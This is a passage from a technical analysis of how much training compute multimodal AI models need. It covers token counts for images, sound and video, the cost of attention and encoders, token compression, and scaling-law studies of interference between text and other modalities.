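| Training the captioning model | Unknown | No stated rule | Probably excluded |
| **Total of included items** | | **2.2 × 10²⁵** | **2.5 × 10²⁵** |

The Commission's total is about 17% higher, almost entirely because of the vision stage. This difference is smaller than the 30% error the Commission accepts and far smaller than the uncertainty in the leak. It could still matter for a model near the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A text run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP followed by a vision stage that adds 15% would total 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold.

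The Commission's approach is the better starting point for estimating the compute used to build a multimodal model, because it treats late fusion and native training alike. The estimate should still list the compute for ready-made parts separately, since a company that already owns a language model and an encoder needs only enough compute for the new training, while a company starting from nothing needs the full amount.

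## How many tokens do images, sound and video become?

An image usually becomes 250 to 4,000 tokens, and a second of sound 25 to 40. A second of video can become fewer than 100 tokens or several thousand, depending mainly on how many frames the developer samples. Under the 6ND rule, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so these rates largely determine how much compute each modality adds.

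### Images

At Image GPT's rate of one token per pixel, a square picture 1,024 pixels on each side would take more than a million tokens. Current models use patches instead. With patches p pixels wide, the count is:

**Tokens = ⌈width ÷ p⌉ × ⌈height ÷ p⌉**

The brackets mean rounding up, because a patch at the edge counts even if the picture only partly fills it. A picture 1,024 pixels on each side becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens with 32-pixel patches and 64 × 64 = 4,096 with 16-pixel patches. Doubling the picture's width and height also quadruples the count.

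Many models merge neighbouring patches before passing them to the language model. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL cuts images into 16-pixel patches, and a small network then combines each 2 × 2 block into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 merges more patches into each token, averaging the 4,096 patches its encoder processes per image down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

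The table compares six models on the same 1,024-pixel square:

| Model | Method | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Emu3.5 | One token per 16-pixel square | 4,096 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | Default allowance per image | about 1,120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32-pixel patches | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16-pixel patches, merged four to one | 1,024 |
| GPT-4o | Shrunk to 768 pixels, then 512-pixel tiles | 765 |
| Gemma 3 | Shrunk to 896 pixels, 14-pixel patches merged sixteen to one | 256 |

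The figures for GPT-4o, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini come from price guides for customers, and developers may train at other resolutions. Billed totals can also include tokens that the model never processes. OpenAI charges for 1.2 tokens per patch with GPT-6 Astra, so it bills this picture's 1,024 patches as 1,229 tokens.

*Emu3.5* (2025) describes how the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trained a model that reads and generates both text and images. In the first stage of pretraining, BAAI shrank every image to at most 1,024 tokens, equivalent to a 512-pixel square. In the second, shorter stage, it allowed up to 4,096 tokens. Wu and colleagues used 32-pixel patches and limited each image to 1,536 tokens in their experiments on native training.

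A billion images would become 0.26 trillion tokens at Gemma 3's rate and 4.1 trillion at Emu3.5's highest rate. Training a model with GPT-4's leaked 280 billion active parameters on those tokens would take 2% as much compute as the text run in the first case and 32% in the second.

### Sound

Audio tokenizers produce a fixed number of tokens per second, whatever the recording contains. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used a tokenizer that turns each second of audio into 40 tokens, each chosen from about 4,000 codes. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives 25 tokens per second in one place and 32 in others.

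Speech takes many more tokens as audio than as text. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 text tokens with 60 to 80 English words, so someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces three or four text tokens per second. A second of the same speech as audio takes 6 to 13 times as many tokens, and training on it takes 6 to 13 times as much compute.

Sound adds few tokens compared with the text that large models train on. At 40 tokens per second, a million hours of audio becomes 0.14 trillion tokens, about 1% of the 13 trillion that GPT-4 was trained on, according to leaked figures.

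### Video

Most models treat video as a series of still images:

**Tokens = seconds × frames per second × tokens per frame**

A video's soundtrack also adds tokens. Google's earlier rates for Gemini were one frame per second, 258 tokens per frame and 32 tokens per second of sound. One frame per second is still the default, but Google has cut the tokens per frame to about a quarter. The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes training the models to work with 66 tokens per frame, so that a million-token input can hold about three hours of video instead of one hour.

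Google's documentation is inconsistent about the current token rate for video. Its video guide gives 66 tokens per frame by default and 258 at high resolution. For Gemini 3 and 4, *Media resolution* gives about 70 and 280, plus 25 tokens per second of sound. *Understand and count tokens* lists 263 tokens per second of video in one section and about 100, including sound, in another.

Measurements by outside researchers support the figure of 66 tokens per frame. *TRACER* (2026), a study of AI for monitoring hospital patients, sent a one-minute clip to two Gemini 3 models at five frames per second. The clip came to 19,823 tokens on both models, close to the 19,800 expected for 300 frames at 66 tokens each. *VideoNexus* (2026) reports that when a Gemini model chose which video frames to look at, its token count was an exact multiple of 66 for 92% of questions.

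*TRACER* reports that Gemini used 1,100 tokens for each video frame sent as a separate image, about 17 times as many as for a frame within a video. Training on stills extracted from videos could therefore take many more tokens than the video rate suggests.

Some models also compress video across time. Qwen3-VL combines each pair of frames before merging patches, which halves the number of tokens. For frames 448 pixels square, *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) gives 196 tokens per pair, or 98 per frame. Another model in the paper's comparison uses 545 tokens per frame.

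### A million hours of video

At Google's earlier rate of 258 tokens for one frame per second, a million hours of video becomes:

10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 258 = 0.93 trillion tokens

Training a model with 280 billion active parameters on them takes:

6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 0.93 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 7% of GPT-4's estimated 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer instead used all 24 frames per second of a typical film, the same footage would become 22 trillion tokens, and training on them would take 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4's whole text run.

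The table repeats the calculation for other sampling choices. It leaves out the soundtrack, which would add 0.12 trillion tokens at 32 per second.

| Sampling | Tokens (trillion) | Compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's text run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini default: 1 frame per second, 66 tokens | 0.24 | 4.0 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL: 2 small frames per second, 72 tokens | 0.52 | 8.7 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Earlier Gemini: 1 frame per second, 258 tokens | 0.93 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
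| Emu3.5, first stage: 0.27 frames per second, up to 1,024 tokens | 1.0 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 8% |
| Emu3.5, second stage: 0.27 frames per second, up to 4,096 tokens | 4.0 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 31% |
| 24 frames per second, 66 tokens | 5.7 | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 45% |
| 24 frames per second, 258 tokens | 22 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 174% |

The highest token count is 94 times the lowest for the same footage. Hours of video alone are therefore a very poor basis for estimating compute, and this applies to OpenAI's disclosure about the hours of video used to train GPT-6 Astra.

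The Emu3.5 rows show settings that its developer, BAAI, used in pretraining. BAAI split each video into scenes and took one frame from the middle of each short scene and frames at regular intervals from each long one, for an average of 0.27 frames per second. BAAI found that this kept the essential content and removed more redundant frames than sampling at a uniform rate.

BAAI's totals are a useful check on the method. It collected 63 million videos, or about 790 years (6.9 million hours) of footage. At 0.27 frames per second and 1,024 tokens per frame, that is 6.9 trillion tokens. The first stage of training used 10.3 trillion tokens, of which 55%, or 5.7 trillion, came from video frames and their transcripts. This should be somewhat lower than the estimate because BAAI discarded some videos and 1,024 tokens was the maximum per frame.

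Training on all 24 frames per second would be hard to justify for a general model, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. But Google warns that sampling one frame per second can miss details in fast action, and it lets customers set a higher rate. A developer who wants a model to follow sport or control a robot may need several frames per second, and the number of tokens rises in proportion unless each frame gets fewer.

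### Attention on long inputs

The 6ND rule leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute for long videos. In each layer, the network compares every token with those before it, then combines information from them according to how relevant they are. In a layer of width d, each step takes about 2d operations per earlier token, so the two together take about 4d.

A token in an input of s tokens has s/2 tokens before it on average. Attention across L layers therefore takes 2Lds operations per token in the forward pass. The backward pass costs twice as much again, bringing the total to 6Lds. Compared with the 6N operations that the rule counts:

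**Extra compute for attention = L × d × s ÷ N**

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For inputs of 8,192 tokens, this gives:

126 × 16,384 × 8,192 ÷ (405 × 10⁹) = 4%

For 131,072 tokens, the result is 67%. The first figure is consistent with Erben and colleagues' detailed count for the same model. In a standard dense network, N is about 12Ld², so the ratio simplifies to s ÷ 12d. This is where the factor of 1/12 in Kaplan and colleagues' condition for ignoring attention comes from.

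Narrower networks reach this point at shorter input lengths. Emu3.5 has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, and BAAI trained it on inputs of 32,768 tokens. By the formula, attention adds 34% to the compute for its 31.2 billion parameters outside the embedding table. Mixture-of-experts models also use relatively more compute on attention, because N counts only their active parameters while every token still goes through attention. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole input, so it overestimates attention compute for models that limit some layers to nearby tokens.

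Video fills long inputs quickly. At Gemini's default of 66 tokens per second for frames and 32 for sound, an input of 8,192 tokens holds about 84 seconds of video, and one of 131,072 tokens holds 22 minutes. At 24 frames per second and 258 tokens per frame, 131,072 tokens hold 21 seconds.

A developer can reduce the compute needed for attention by cutting videos into short clips, but then the model can't learn how events far apart in a video are connected. If GPT-4 had Llama's proportions, training on the million hours of video at 258 tokens per frame would take about 7.6% of the text run's compute with inputs of 8,192 tokens and 12% with inputs of 131,072. Input length therefore has a substantial effect, but a much smaller one than frame rate.

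Attention's total compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, because each token takes more compute as the input grows. Cutting the tokens in an input by three quarters therefore cuts its attention compute by fifteen sixteenths. *From Models to Systems* (2026), a survey of efficient multimodal learning, describes reducing redundant visual tokens as a central way to speed up multimodal models.

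### Encoders

Token counts also understate the compute if a model has separate encoders. An encoder usually processes the patches before they are merged into the smaller number of tokens that the language model receives.

Gemma 3's image encoder has about 417 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the 4-billion-parameter version of the language model. But it processes 4,096 patches for every 256 tokens it passes on. If the developer trained both parts, the encoder would take:

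6 × 417 × 10⁶ × 4,096 = 1.0 × 10¹³ FLOP per image

The language model would take 6.1 × 10¹² FLOP for the same image, which is 40% less. An estimate based only on the language model's parameters and tokens would miss more than half of the compute for images.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, measured a similar effect in a model that handles images, sound and text. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MegaScale-Omni*, a paper on the company's training system, give this profile for one batch, with images, sound and text in the ratio 4:4:2:

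| Component | Parameters | Compute (thousand trillion FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 1 billion | 14.7 | 30% |
| Sound encoder | 2 billion | 4.54 | 9% |
| Language model | 12 billion | 29.0 | 60% |

The two encoders add 66% to the language model's compute. The image encoder has a twelfth of the language model's parameters but uses half as much compute, so it must process about six times as many patches as the language model processes tokens, use much of its compute for attention, or both.

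Encoders used 40% of the compute for this batch, which is probably near the upper end because the batch contained far more images and sound than text. Elsewhere in the paper, Xue and colleagues give a lower maximum, saying that encoders can take up to 30% of a multimodal model's compute.

In Huawei's *HyperParallel-Mpipe* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the image encoder's share was much smaller. It used 2.88 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the language model used 4.76 × 10¹⁸, so the encoder added 6% to the language model's compute. The encoder processed a sequence four times as long as the language model's, but each of its layers was several hundred times smaller.

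The main reason for the difference is the size of the language model. If ByteDance's two encoders were attached to a language model with 280 billion active parameters instead of 12 billion, they would add about 3% to the compute. Gemma 3's encoder would add 2.4% to the compute for each image. Encoders therefore take a large share of compute mainly in small multimodal models, unless the developer of a large model also makes the encoders much bigger.

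### Compressing visual tokens

Neighbouring patches of sky or wall contain almost the same information, so researchers have tried to discard or merge tokens without losing accuracy. The savings can be large, but the loss of accuracy depends on the visual task.

*DUET-VLM* (Singh, Kandala and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker AMD, compresses images in two stages. The first keeps the patches that receive the most attention inside the encoder, merges some of the others into small groups and drops the rest. The second works inside the language model, where it removes the half of the image tokens least relevant to the user's question after layer 16 and the rest after layer 24.

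Singh and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that normally uses 576 tokens per image, with this compression. The model kept 99.7% of its accuracy with 67% fewer image tokens and 97.6% with 89% fewer. Training took 31% less time for an accuracy loss of under 1%. The time saving is less than half of even the 67% cut in image tokens because processing the text and running the image encoder still take time.

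Averages like these can hide large losses on individual tests. In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) shrank the input images of Qwen2-VL-7B without retraining the model. With 75% fewer tokens, it kept 91% of its average performance across eight tests. But its score fell from 80.7 to 64.9 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and from 81.6 to 65.0 on ChartQA, which tests reading charts.

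Shrinking the images also beat four more sophisticated methods, which kept only 83% to 85% of the average. Liao and colleagues conclude that many questions in common tests can be answered from a blurry image, so the tests are poor at detecting what compression destroys. At higher compression, the sophisticated methods did better than shrinking on charts. With 89% fewer tokens, the best of them scored 48.4 on ChartQA, compared with 24.8 for shrinking.

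None of the methods in that comparison retrained the model. *Glance, then Select* (2026) notes that training can recover much of the accuracy lost when few tokens are kept, and proposes a method that keeps 5% of them. In *VisCo*, Zheng and Liu (2026) train a model to summarise an image in a few new tokens and report stable results even with one. Their method uses the whole vision-language model as the compressor, so the model still has to process the original tokens once. This reduces the compute needed to reuse an image, but would save little if each image appears only once in training.

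Google's reduction from 258 to 66 tokens per frame is the best evidence that compression works in a leading model. Google says Gemini 2.5 performs "competitively" at the lower rate but gives no figure for the loss in performance. Google's developer guide still recommends 280 tokens per frame for reading dense text or small details in video, which fits Liao and colleagues' results.

Some savings apply only after training. Google's newer Gemini models can load only selected parts of a long video, depending on the question, which uses up to 88% fewer tokens. Pretraining usually has no question to guide the selection. For the same reason, AMD's second stage suits training on questions and answers better than training on raw web pages.

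A model that generates images can't drop the tokens it has to predict, so its developer needs a tokenizer that describes the whole picture with fewer tokens. The tokenizer for BAAI's Emu3.5 uses a quarter as many tokens per image as the one for its predecessor, Emu3, and reconstructs the picture better. To achieve this, BAAI enlarged the tokenizer network to 455 million parameters and its list of codes to 131,072.

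## Does adding images or sound make text more expensive to learn?

Adding images can increase the compute needed to learn text, but experiments disagree about how much, and some find no effect. Token counts give the compute for processing images and sound, but they can't be used to predict how well a network learns text when it learns everything with the same parameters. If the other data makes text harder to learn, which researchers call interference, the developer needs a larger model or more text to reach the same text loss. If the other data helps, text takes less compute to learn, which offsets part of the compute spent on images.

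If a developer adds 10 image tokens for every 100 text tokens, processing them takes 10% more compute. For the model to predict text as well as a text-only model does, the developer would need 4.7% more compute in total according to one set of experiments from 2026, and about 21% more according to another.

### The compensation rule

The lower figure comes from Wu and colleagues, a team from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on up to 250 billion text tokens. To these they added captioned images and documents that mix pictures with text. The added data came to 10%, 20% or 30% of the number of text tokens, or up to 75 billion tokens. For each mixture, they found the lowest text loss that any of their models reached at each level of compute, and fitted this curve:

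**L = E + (K ÷ C)^β**

C is the compute spent on text tokens alone. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and β sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as C grows. A larger K means that models trained on that mixture learn text less efficiently. Wu and colleagues gave every mixture the same E and β, so only K differs between mixtures.

A run with images matches the loss of a text-only run when K ÷ C is the same for both. If the text-only run used compute C₀, the run with images therefore needs text compute of C₀ times the ratio of the two K values. With Γ for that ratio and r for the number of multimodal tokens per text token, the rule is:

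**Total compute = (1 + r) × Γ × C₀**

| Multimodal tokens per text token (r) | Γ | Total compute compared with text only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | +4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | +9.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | +16.9% |

Γ is below 1 in every row, so the models with images needed less text to reach the same loss. Each multimodal token replaced about half a text token at the lowest ratio and slightly more than a third of one at the highest.

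Benchmark scores are consistent with this. The largest model averaged 44.8% on 16 text tests when trained on 250 billion text tokens alone, and 46.0% when trained on the same amount of text with another 75 billion multimodal tokens. The second model also used 30% more compute, so this doesn't show that adding images is a compute-efficient way to improve text performance.

The fit can't show whether Γ changes as models grow, because sharing E and β makes Γ the same at every loss. The rule also compares the best model for each mixture at a given compute budget, so a developer may have to change the model's size to get the predicted result. Wu and colleagues say that the rule does not guarantee recovery at a fixed size or with a fixed amount of text. They also used training loss instead of loss on held-out text, reasoning that the models saw each token about once.

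### A formula for interference

Khandelwal and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models on text, images and sound in 268 runs, which took about 300,000 hours on Nvidia GH200 chips. The models had 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters and saw up to 150 billion tokens. They started from a standard scaling law and replaced its parameter and token counts with "effective" ones:

**L = E + A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β**

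**Effective parameters = N × e^(c(1 − h))**

**Effective tokens = unique tokens × φ × e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)**

In the formula for text loss, h is text's share of all training tokens, and 1 − h is the share of everything else. The coefficient c measures capacity sharing. A negative c means the other data takes up part of the network, leaving a smaller model for text. For text, c is −0.457, so a model trained on 10% text would predict text as if it had 66% of its parameters.

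The coefficients v₁ and v₂ measure transfer from images and sound, and h₁ and h₂ are their shares of the tokens. A positive coefficient means that the other modality's data acts like extra text, and a negative one means that it cancels some of the text. For images it is −0.558. With a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel:

0.558 × (1 trillion ÷ 1.1 trillion) × 100 billion = 51 billion text tokens

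The remaining term, φ, reduces the value of repeated data. It equals 1 if the model sees everything once.

Khandelwal and colleagues don't calculate how much compute it would take to make up for the images, but their coefficients are enough to do so. With 10 image tokens per 100 text tokens, images make up 9.1% of the mixture. Keeping the text loss unchanged then requires:

- parameters: e^(0.457 × 0.091) = 1.042 times as many
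- text tokens: e^(0.558 × 0.091) = 1.052 times as many
- image tokens: 10% on top of the text

1.042 × 1.052 × 1.10 = 1.21

The total is 21% more compute than for text alone. The same calculation for the other ratios gives the last column of this table:

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Compute for those tokens alone | Total extra, Wu and colleagues | Total extra, calculated from Khandelwal and colleagues |
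|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.7% | 21% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% | 42% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% | 64% |

### How firm are these numbers?

The figure of 51 billion cancelled tokens is less reliable than the total of 21%. Adding images lowers both the effective parameters and the effective tokens, and the two effects are hard to separate in the fit. When Khandelwal and colleagues left out their largest model, the transfer coefficient for images halved to −0.277, which would cancel only 25 billion tokens, while the capacity coefficient became more negative, at −0.706.

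The sum of the two coefficients, which determines the compute, stayed between −0.98 and −1.11 in all the fits by model size except the one that used only the two smallest models, where it was −0.70. The extra compute for 10 image tokens per 100 text tokens is therefore 20–22% in most fits and 17% in that one. Dropping the transfer term barely affected the average error, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%.

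Predicting new runs is a harder test of the formula. For a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 185 billion text tokens and 15 billion tokens of images and sound, it predicted a text loss of 2.49, and the actual loss was 2.43. The fitted exponents imply that lowering the loss by this 2.5% would take almost twice the compute, because most of the loss remains no matter how much compute is used. Comparisons between mixtures at the same scale should be more accurate, because an error that affects both mixtures cancels out.

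The loss also varies by chance, though repeating runs with different random seeds changed it by less than 0.3%. For a run like the one above, a 0.3% difference in loss corresponds to about a 9% difference in compute. Wu and colleagues found text savings of about that size, 5% to 10%. Both studies fitted curves through many runs, which averages out some of the noise, but it would be unwise to treat a Γ of 0.95 as clearly different from 1.

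### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two teams count parameters differently. Wu and colleagues count active parameters without the embedding table, while Khandelwal and colleagues count all parameters, including the table, which makes up almost half of their smallest model and 13% of their largest. Converting Khandelwal and colleagues' result to Wu and colleagues' method changes the 21% to between 21% and 22%, so the counting method explains almost none of the gap between the two teams' results.

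The models also handle images differently. Wu and colleagues' models take in image patches but learn to predict only text. Khandelwal and colleagues' models represent images as discrete codes and have to predict those as well as text, which gives the same parameters a second large task. In half of their image data, the caption comes first so that the model learns to generate the picture.

Indirect evidence suggests that image generation causes the conflict. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated the two image tasks, text data helped the models understand images (a coefficient of +0.400) but hurt their ability to generate them (−0.716). Images may not affect text in the same way. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compared ways of turning images into codes and found that none ranked best on every task, which suggests a trade-off between modelling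 text and predicting image codes.

But generating images doesn't always make a model worse at text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that generate images by diffusion (removing noise step by step) instead of by predicting codes. It found that images barely affected language performance, and that caption text caused more of the harm than the images did.

Captions also seem to be the main problem in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026). The study trained dense models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters with a ready-made image encoder, and fitted separate formulas for captioned images and for web documents with pictures. For text loss, a token of captioned-image data was worth 0.44 of a text token, and a token from a web document with pictures was worth 0.77. Both kinds of data also carried a penalty for differing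 from ordinary text, which could grow four times as large for captions as for web documents. Captions are short and disconnected, unlike web documents with pictures, which read much like any other web page.

By our calculation from Liew and colleagues' coefficients, their 300-million-parameter model would need about 6% more compute to match the text-only loss when trained with mixed documents, and 15% more with captions. These estimates, which don't appear in their paper, assume a text run of 34 billion tokens and 10 tokens of image data per 100 text tokens.

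| Experiment | Image data | How the model handles images | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Captioned images and mixed documents | Patches, input only | 4.7% |
| Liew and colleagues | Mixed documents | Encoder, input only | 6% (calculated) |
| Liew and colleagues | Captioned images | Encoder, input only | 15% (calculated) |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Captioned images, half with the caption first | Codes, input and output | 21% (calculated) |

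On these figures, the text that comes with the images could explain about half of the disagreement, and predicting image codes could explain some of the rest. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differ in architecture, data quality and scale.

The two middle rows are also the least certain. Most of Liew and colleagues' runs contained at least 40% image data, so a 9% share is below the range that most of their data covers. In their formula, the penalty for text doesn't shrink with longer training or larger models. With GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens and the same share of captions, the formula would imply that no further training could make up for the penalty, but it more likely fails at that scale.

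### Removing the pictures

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), by an overlapping team, separates the effect of the images from the effect of the text around them. The team trained pairs of models at the same six sizes as before, with 30 multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens. One model in each pair received the images normally, while the other received the same meaningless padding in place of every image patch. Both models saw the same captions and documents in the same order and used the same amount of compute.

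Removing the pictures barely changed the models' loss on ordinary text. The padded models' loss ranged from 0.095% lower to 0.128% higher and averaged 0.006% lower. Scores on 15 general language tests were also close.

The images helped the models predict the text that accompanied them. Without the images, the loss on that text was 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. The images also helped with some spatial problems posed entirely in words. The largest model averaged 44.3% on a set of these problems when trained with images and 39.9% when trained without them, although the gap did not grow steadily with model size. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

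This result changes how to read the compensation rule. If padding works as well as pictures, the images in the earlier experiment did not reduce the need for text. The reduction must have come mainly from the captions and documents, which are also text. Training on that text without the images would presumably have given the same benefit for less compute, but the model would not have learned to interpret images.

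The padding experiment shows that image content need not interfere with text when images are only an input. It can't resolve the disagreement with Khandelwal and colleagues, because its models never had to predict an image.

For that kind of model, the compute for the added tokens is a reasonable estimate of the total extra compute, though it may be slightly too high. A model that also generates images from codes may need roughly twice that amount. Adding 1.3 trillion image tokens to GPT-4's text run of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken an extra 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Wu and colleagues' rule, or 4.4 × 10²⁴ by Khandelwal and colleagues' formula. Both figures are long extrapolations, since each team's largest run used less than a three-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

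### Adding images late

Interference can be much worse if a model trains on images after text. Liew and colleagues trained models on the same text and captioned images in different orders, with captions making up 45% of the total. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached a text loss of 3.03 when they mixed the data from the start. When they trained on text alone for a little under half of the run and then mixed the captions with the remaining text, the loss was 3.16. When they trained on all the text first and then only on captions, it was 5.85.

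The late captions improved the model's caption predictions but did not consistently improve its scores on image tests. The advantage for captions shrank from 0.159 to 0.095 as the model grew from 300 million parameters to 1 billion. Liew and colleagues conclude that early mixing is better, especially for larger models.

Khandelwal and colleagues saw a similar problem when they continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter text model for another 50 billion tokens. When 40 billion of those tokens were text, the text loss ended at 2.59, within about 1% of the formula's prediction. When only 10 billion were text, it ended at 2.78, which was 6.7% higher than predicted. They think longer training would have lowered it.

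A developer who adds vision to a finished language model therefore has to keep training on text as well. Those text tokens take as much compute as any others, so the compute total for the vision stage should include them.

### Sound

Sound interferes with learning text less than images do. Khandelwal and colleagues' transfer coefficient from sound to text is slightly positive, at +0.146, but it varied so much between fits that it can't be distinguished from zero. The capacity term applies equally to sound and images, so under the formula sound still makes text slightly harder to learn. With 10 sound tokens per 100 text tokens, matching the text-only loss would take 13% to 15% more compute, of which 10 percentage points are for the sound tokens themselves.

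In another set of runs, they kept the text at 100 billion tokens and split another 50 billion between images and sound in different proportions. The text loss stayed about the same. They suggest that the network may send each modality to different experts, but in their own measurements, text, images and sound used the same experts in almost the same proportions, and the differences shrank in larger models. The steady text loss is weak evidence anyway, because the formula predicts a change of less than 1% between those mixtures.

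The reverse effect is much larger. Images interfere with sound more than with text (−0.795), and sound has by far the largest capacity coefficient, at −1.87. A model trained on 10% sound would predict sound as if it had only 19% of its parameters, so it would need more than five times as many parameters to match a model trained on sound alone, even before counting the interference from images. A developer who wants a model to be good at sound as well as text could therefore need far more compute than the number of sound tokens suggests.

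Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) tests all of this more directly by comparing a text-only model, a vision model and a model trained on everything, all with the same number of parameters. Mixing the modalities early in pretraining did not harm language ability. Adding images or sound did not measurably improve it, but text substantially improved performance on images and sound. Alibaba says the models had the same data for each modality and exactly the same compute. It is hard to see how both could be true, since the combined model had extra data.

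Problems can still appear after pretraining. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that models with audio fall behind their text-only counterparts, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, on benchmarks. To avoid this, the developers of the paper's own model, Audex, trained it on all the post-training text they had used for an earlier language model, plus audio data. This again takes compute, because the model has to process all the text as well as the audio.

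### Repeated images and recordings

Good image and sound data is scarcer than text, so developers may train on it several times. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, n passes over the same data are worth:

**φ = 1 + R × (1 − e^(−(n − 1) ÷ R))**

R is the most that repetition can ever add, measured in passes over new data. It is 1.00 for images and 1.76 for sound. Each further pass takes as much compute as the first but is worth less:

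| Pass | Value for images | Value for sound |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 63% | 76% |
| Third | 23% | 43% |
| Fourth | 9% | 24% |
| Fifth | 3% | 14% |

Five passes over a set of images take five times the compute of one pass, but help the model slightly less than one pass over twice as many new images would. Actual training runs gave similar results. In the larger models, five passes over 5 billion image tokens did worse than one pass over 15 billion new ones. For sound, five passes did about as well as 10 billion new tokens, while the formula predicts 13 billion.

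Repeating text seems to hurt training less. Khandelwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to four passes over text did little harm, and the GPT-4 leak describes four passes over code. Architecture may partly explain the difference, since they also cite work in which mixture-of-experts models overfit to repeated text sooner than dense models.

Repeated images harmed text as much as new ones, because the formula counts every token a model sees, including repeats, towards the images' share of the mixture. By the third pass, repeated images take as much compute and interfere with text as much as new ones, but provide less than a quarter of the benefit.

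Khandelwal and colleagues recommend stopping after about two passes, but they exceed that in their own worked example. For a model with 120 billion parameters, a budget of 15 trillion tokens, and a limited supply of images and sound, they find that the lowest combined loss comes from 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 over the sound, with more than 5 trillion of the available text tokens left unused. They get this result because they weight the three modalities equally, and a developer who cared more about text would choose fewer repeats.

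## Do images need more data than text as models grow?

Studies disagree on whether images need more data than text as models grow. A model that learns to generate images may need its image data to grow faster than its text data, but there is no clear sign of this in models that only take images as input. The answer affects how a developer should divide compute between a larger network and more tokens. It also affects whether there are enough images to train on, since repeating them soon stops helping.

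### How researchers find the best split

By the 6ND rule, a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP can train a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or one with 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. The compute-optimal size is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. A smaller model can't make full use of the data, and a larger one is trained on too little.

To find it, researchers train models of many sizes with the same compute, giving each as many tokens as the budget allows. The loss forms a U-shaped curve when they plot it against the logarithm of model size. They fit a parabola to the curve and take its lowest point, then repeat the process at several budgets and fit power laws through the minima:

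**N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, where a + b = 1**

The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to N × D. If both are 0.5, a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as many tokens. With a higher data exponent, b, the best number of tokens grows faster as compute increases.

The exponent describes how data needs grow with model size, which is separate from how much data a model of a given size needs. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict small pictures one pixel at a time. The best models needed more than 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text. But at higher resolutions, the best model size grew much faster than the best amount of data.

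### The evidence for a gap

*Beyond Language Modeling*, by Tong and colleagues at Meta and New York University, found the clearest difference between images and text. The team trained models from scratch to predict text token by token and to generate images by diffusion. A ready-made, frozen encoder turned each image or video frame into 256 tokens. With budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP, the team measured loss separately on held-out text and held-out images to find the best split of compute between model size and data for each.

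For dense models, the data exponent was 0.53 for language and 0.63 for images. With 100 times the compute, the best number of tokens would rise 11-fold for language and 18-fold for images.

The difference is larger when two models of the same size are compared. Since N grows as C^a, compute grows as N^(1/a), and the best number of tokens grows as N^(b/a):

- Language: 0.53 ÷ 0.47 = 1.13
- Images: 0.63 ÷ 0.37 = 1.70

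The ratio of image tokens to text tokens therefore grows as N^0.57. It rises 14-fold from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold from 1 billion to 1 trillion. If a 1-billion-parameter model did best with one image token for every ten text tokens, a trillion-parameter model would need about five image tokens for every text token.

This comparison assumes that images get far more compute than text at the larger size. If both get the same compute, the ratio grows only as C^0.10. It would rise 2.7-fold between 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4's estimated 2.15 × 10²⁵.

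Tong and colleagues conclude that a developer must either train too little on images or use too much compute on text. A developer could also raise the share of images in the training data, but images would then take most of the compute.

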